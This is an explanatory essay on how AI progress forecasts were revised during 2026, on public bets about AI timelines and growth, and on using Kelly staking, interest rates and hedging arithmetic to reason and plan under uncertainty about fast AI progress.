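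The April revision had better evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that three newly tested models had continued the fast trend, and that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady exponential, that second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so a third of his 18-month shift could have come from his impression of a single model.

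November's change is the easiest to criticize as an overreaction, because its largest cause was a single assessment of one company, with much of the evidence redacted. The measure involved had also been among the weakest in the grading of *AI 2027*. In February the forecasters thought that AI was speeding up research by less than the scenario had scheduled. By November Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of schedule. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI's contribution rose sharply in those nine months or one of the estimates was badly wrong.

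Even so, a large revision was the right response if METR's central estimate was sound. Their model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance, so anyone who left their forecast unchanged was ignoring their own model. Mowshowitz thinks some people have revised too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along.

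Ryan Greenblatt also moved his forecast dates later in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. In 2026 he moved them earlier again. One main reason, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, was that Opus 4.5 and a rival OpenAI model had beaten his expectations, and their successors had then beaten his raised expectations. By then he estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025, making that year one of the fastest on record.

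### How far the record can be trusted

Almost all of the resolved forecasts cover one to three years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

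The resolved questions provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. If AI improves faster than people expect, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so a dozen misses in the same direction may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. Most of the recent questions also come from a period of acceleration, and forecasters who underestimate progress in such a period might overestimate it in the next one. Todd, whose benchmark forecasts were too low, thinks his revenue forecast for the end of 2026 might turn out too high.

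Accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whose long-range views are best. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted results on the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later, and the small difference (p = 0.39) favoured the second group. FRI found no correlation between accuracy on its resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but differ by decades in the timelines they infer from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades because he considers benchmarks a weak guide to progress towards full automation.

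Survey results also depend on who takes part. People who follow an AI newsletter volunteered for the AI Digest survey, and only about a third of them gave ranges. That third was presumably more careful than the rest. Wording can distort results just as much. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same milestone shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years. Early readers of LEAP mistook a figure of 23% for the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that description. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

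This record supports expecting a benchmark score a little sooner than a typical expert predicts, and treating a company leader's date as somewhat early. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will run a research laboratory, because no forecast of that kind has yet come true.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November, forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as AI began to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks progress is on course to become very rapid very soon. Many other forecasts were made before METR's assessment, so the forecasts below differ partly because people answered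 at different times.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
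| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2050 |

Mowshowitz's forecast is close to the AI Futures Project's in practice. He would be surprised to see nothing near SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, but he thinks past observations are too noisy to determine the year.

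METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model's creator objected that one input in the larger model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. A forecaster who distrusts it has reason to prefer the later date, although the simpler model's calculations came nine months before METR's evidence from Anthropic.

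Other forecasters expect slower progress for reasons that METR's assessment does not address. Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, partly because faster AI research would not necessarily lead to mastery of fields where results take years to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change because organisations adopt new technology slowly, however capable the models are.

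The LEAP medians look furthest from the other forecasts, but LEAP asked about a more demanding milestone. Most of the panel would have to agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks involved, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The medians also assume that this happens before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80% likely. A company could automate its own research years before most of such a panel agreed that AI had mastered law, teaching and management. Still, even assuming the milestone is reached this century, the experts gave only a 25% chance of reaching it by 2039. Differences in definition would not reconcile that forecast with the view that AI has roughly even odds of surpassing top experts before 2028.

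## Betting and hedging between fast growth and a plateau

People who disagree about the future of AI still have to decide now what to study, where to invest and which policies to prepare. Some have also bet money on their forecasts. A bet tests their beliefs, because each side thinks the odds favour it and the result shows who was right. People hedge to protect their plans, and a hedge can be worth buying even at an expected loss, as home insurance usually is.

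A single contract can serve as both a bet and a hedge. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between two people who both expect slower progress than in *AI 2027*. They bet on whether there will be a crash by 2029, using criteria based on the revenue of three prominent AI companies. If there is, Remmelt, one of the two, receives $25,000. He puts the chance at about a quarter and treats the bet as a hedge, since he would use the money to organise resistance to the weakened companies. His opponent, an experienced trader, puts the chance at about 4% and hopes to make a profit.

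### Public wagers on AI progress

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

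At those stakes, Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident to break even, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI falls short. The announcement therefore includes a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In an early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet has about a year left to run. AI has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so the discovery task looks much more achievable than it did in 2024. If AI fails at the prize-calibre books and screenplays, however, one more failure would lose Brundage the bet.

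Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against *AI 2027* and confirmed two bets within weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would be less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021. He loses $800 if he is wrong and wins $100 if he is right, so he needs to be 89% confident to expect to break even. The possible judges include the three leading AI systems when the bet is decided.

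Most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. More bets on that question would raise the stakes without testing anything else, so Kokotajlo and colleagues asked for conditional bets on what would follow an explosion. The AI Futures Project also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. These payments can improve a forecast immediately, but a bet may take years to produce any information.

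*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a larger wager from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% probability that MacAskill's side wins. The bet is on economic effects, so someone could expect AI's time horizon to keep doubling every four months and still bet on Moll's side.

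### How much to stake

The Kelly rule gives the share of a bettor's funds that maximises their long-run growth:

f = (pb − q)/b

Here p is the probability of winning, q is 1 − p, and b is the profit per dollar staked. For someone who gives explosive growth a 30% chance and is offered 4-to-1 odds, the formula gives a stake of (0.3 × 4 − 0.7)/4, or 12.5% of their funds. If the true probability is only 20%, that stake adds risk with no expected profit.

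The rule assumes that money is equally useful whether the bettor wins or loses. This may be wrong for a bet on AI, since very fast growth could make almost everyone rich. Let w be the value of money in the fast-growth world relative to its value otherwise. The bettor then maximises

pw · ln(1 + bf) + q · ln(1 − f),

and the best stake is

f = (pwb − q)/(b(pw + q)).

| Relative value of money under fast growth (w) | Result of the formula | Best stake |
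|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.9% | Nothing |
| 0.75 | 5.4% | 5.4% of funds |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% of funds |
| 2 | 33% | 33% of funds |

If money is worth half as much under fast growth, the best stake on fast growth is zero. The calculated stake is negative, so this bettor would even gain by taking the other side, although they think fast growth is more likely than the odds imply. People may therefore decline to bet on forecasts they believe. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged Elon Musk to back his forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025. A refusal would be weak evidence of what Musk believes, because $10 million is small beside his fortune and might matter even less to him in a world with such AI.

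For people who expect AI to take their jobs, money could be worth more under fast growth, so w would be above 1. w is harder to judge for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The charity might badly need money during an economic explosion, or the money might come too late to help.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that AI will end the world cannot use winnings paid afterwards, so the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid his opponent in advance. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. If AI beyond human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan describes a similar 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Colbourn $250 and expects $500 back on the same date.

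Both bets work like loans that the pessimist never has to repay if the world ends. If r is the yearly return after inflation that the money could earn elsewhere and T is the number of years, the pessimist breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is

1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

With a return of 3%, Caplan breaks even if the chance of not being repaid is 27% for Yudkowsky's 13-year bet and 44% for Colbourn's, which lasts just under four years. He therefore comes out ahead with Colbourn if his chance of repayment is above about 56%.

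A pessimist should compare the bet with an ordinary loan, since a bank could not collect after the end of the world either. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who said they were borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe it. In a discussion of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but suggested that people take out bank loans first, for as long as those were worthwhile, and only then accept his bet.

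Caplan's inference is weak. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of survival would still see a 50% chance of having to repay the debts, and banks lend little to people without a steady income. A public bet can also be worth making on poor terms, because it shows others that the pessimist is serious.

### Default, disputes and delay

The two sides of the growth bet have set no money aside, so the winner would have to rely on the loser's honour and concern for reputation to get paid. Putting the stakes in escrow would prevent default but could be expensive. If the escrow account only kept pace with inflation while other investments earned 3% a year more, the sceptics would give up about $60,000 on their $240,000 stake by early 2034, which is as much as they could win. Investing the escrowed money would avoid most of this cost, but the two sides would have to agree on the investment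 and its risks.

Bettors may also disagree about who won. The growth bet names an official data series, excludes AI systems from the population count and provides for close calls. The Marcus–Brundage bet gives its judges broad discretion, including over whether AI could have done a task that nobody asked it to do. They may allow roughly $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of a person's work per task. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has transformed the economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan himself judges whether the conditions are plausibly met, so the bet depends on trust as much as on wording.

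Precise terms make a bet easier to settle, but they also narrow what it tests. MacAskill would lose his bet even if growth reached 14% in a year, which would be extraordinary. Long bets also give forecasters little feedback, since the result of a bet that ends in 2033 can't inform decisions in 2027.

### Interest rates as a market forecast

Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below 5.5%, the return at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply a related idea to whole markets. They argue that these rates, called real interest rates, should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who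 expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard formula for the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth of consumption, and γ sets how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is negligible and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%.

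Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates had preceded faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023, when they first published the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have since risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the 30-year real rate in the US near 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high. A rough calculation gives the probability of transformative AI that this could imply. Suppose that explosive growth or extinction would make a bond practically worthless to its owner. If investors give this a probability P during the bond's life of h years, then

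1 − P = ((1 + r₀)/(1 + r))^h,

where r is the actual rate and r₀ is what it would be without AI. If r₀ is 2.5%, the probability is 14% over 30 years. If r₀ is 2% it is 25%, and if r₀ is 1% it is 44%. Nobody can observe r₀, so the 30-year rate can't settle the question.

Ten-year bonds are more informative about the near future. An even chance of 30% growth or extinction within ten years would add about 7 percentage points to their yield. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.34% in October 2026, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), and part of that compensates for inflation. If the theory is right, bond investors as a group thought the chance was well below even. They could still have expected AI to improve exponentially without such extreme effects.

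### Do interest rates reveal beliefs about AI?

Analysts disagree about why rates rose. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. They attributed more of it to inflation and government deficits. Robertson's sources also point to borrowing by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies, which had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Such borrowing can raise rates even if ordinary savers expect nothing unusual from AI.

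Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks yields have risen because traders are more confident about growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. He notes that AI shares fell sharply in early November while long-term yields hardly moved. If building data centres had been driving yields up, he argues, fears of tighter rules on building them should have brought yields down. This evidence covers only one week, but it counts against AI as the main cause of the rise.

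*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raises growth expectations. Yields fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

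In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, a typical release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. But yields could also fall when investors expect AI to enrich its owners at the expense of other people, or to enrich wealthy people who save much of their gains. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, in which AI growth makes government debt safer by improving public finances. The results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show whether investors expect it to bring rapid growth.

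The low value of money under fast growth also weakens the argument from interest rates. An investor who expects AI to make money worthless gains little from a bet on higher rates that pays off just as that happens. The bet is attractive only if other people come to expect the same early enough for the investor to enjoy the profit. If investors don't make the bet, rates rise only when millions of households save less, so rates may reflect the views of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors. Households that fear losing their income to AI may instead save more, which would push rates down.

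Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most savers are not acting as if extinction or enormous shared wealth were close, but they are of little use for predicting whether AI will reach a given milestone by 2031.

### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that explosive growth would raise companies' profits but also the interest rates at which investors discount those profits, and that a risk of extinction would lower share prices. AI companies' share prices may also be high partly because households buy the shares as insurance against losing income to AI, which Chen (2026) models in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of that paper from Chen's outline, and he notes that its result about decisions to block AI development is wrong as stated.

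In the main example, a sudden advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 75% of what it had. Under the model's assumptions about risk, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household, so it should own more AI stocks than its forecast alone would justify.

AI shares protect households only partly, because households cannot buy founders' stakes, most shares in private companies, or shares in companies that don't exist yet. The shares would also probably fall if progress stalled, so buying them would leave someone whose job depends on AI more exposed to a plateau.

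### Preparing for fast growth without abandoning other plans

Most hedges are preparations rather than investments. Suppose a small organisation could spend two months' income preparing for fast growth, and that fast growth would cost it 20 months' income if it were unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of fast growth is above 10%, since the expected loss is then more than two months' income. If preparation prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 20%.

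This arithmetic can make any preparation for a large enough disaster look worthwhile, unless it also counts the loss from preparing for a disaster that doesn't happen. An organisation that abandoned its long-term plans, stopped training junior staff and spent its reserves would suffer if progress stalled. The table assumes it would lose 12 months' income.

| Plan | Loss if growth is fast | Loss if progress stalls |
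|---|---|---|
| Ignore fast growth | 20 | 0 |
| Prepare and keep long-term plans | 2 | 2 |
| Abandon long-term plans | 0 | 12 |

Abandoning long-term plans has an expected loss of 12(1 − p), where p is the probability of fast growth. Preparing while keeping those plans has an expected loss of 2, so it is better than abandoning them unless p is above 83%, and it is the best option for any p between 10% and 83%. Two people who put fast growth at 20% and 80% should therefore make the same choice, even though they would bet against each other.

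The range shrinks as preparation gets more expensive. If preparing costs five months' income, it is best between 25% and 58%, and above seven and a half months it is never best. Sarma and colleagues add that tools built for a demanding scenario are often useful in milder ones, which lowers the real cost. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would be valuable even if AI stopped improving.

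### Reversible steps and signals agreed in advance

Waiting for evidence has value when a step can't be undone. Suppose a student is thinking of leaving a medical degree to work on AI. The move is worth 10 if growth is fast and -8 if progress stalls, and the two are equally likely. Leaving now has an expected value of 1. If the student could wait a year, learn which world they are in and leave only if growth is fast, the expected value would be half of what the move was still worth. Waiting is therefore better unless it reduces the gain by more than 80%. A year's leave from the degree might provide most of the benefit while keeping both choices open.

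The same logic applies when a whole society adopts AI. Chow and colleagues cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that people should adopt a potentially disastrous technology gradually if they can't reverse the decision. But in a race, waiting can be as irreversible as acting, because competitors or the technology itself may remove the choice.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners agree in advance on the signals that would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Planners should adjust safety measures in response to such advances in capability, but can wait for effects on jobs and productivity before making changes to the workforce. Agreeing beforehand makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence.

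A signal also has to come early enough. If preparation takes m months and the time horizon doubles every d months, a planner who wants to be ready when the horizon reaches H should start when it reaches

H / 2^(m/d).

Suppose an agency needs a year to prepare for AI that can do month-long projects, or 167 hours of work. If the length of project AI can do doubles every seven months, the agency should start preparing when AI can do projects of about 51 hours. If it doubles every four months, the agency should start at about 21 hours, a level the best models passed before November 2026. If it waited until AI could do month-long projects, it would be a year late in either case.

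No plan should depend on a single test. An agency that relied only on METR's time horizons would have seen no change during the six-month gap in 2026. Sarma and colleagues advise combining several imperfect signals, such as results on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them.

### Planning for 2027 and for later

Mowshowitz says a plan about AI must not rely on having more time if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and must have a fallback if the crucial events happen later. He says he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, so for now the first requirement mostly favours buying time.

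A different approach is to concentrate on the scenario in which one's actions matter most. If fast growth has a 40% chance and an hour's work would do three times as much good there as under slow growth, the expected benefit of the next hour is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if spent preparing for fast growth and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if spent preparing for slow growth. If each additional hour did as much good as the first, all the effort should go to fast growth.

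But the first hour on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of effort, the best split is in proportion to those two numbers, with two thirds of the effort for fast growth and one third for slow. An hour's work can also achieve less under fast growth, because there is less time for it to have an effect. If it did half as much good as under slow growth, the best share for fast growth would fall to a quarter. A four-year research programme would be nearly useless for a 2027 arrival, while an agreement to slow development could matter enormously.

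Betting and hedging are compatible if the fallback is secured first. A safety organisation could keep a year's running costs in reserve and put most of its remaining effort into preparing for fast growth by 2027. It would then survive a plateau without dividing its effort equally between the two scenarios. One researcher can specialise completely in short timelines if colleagues are working on longer ones, but a government has nobody else to cover the scenario it neglects.
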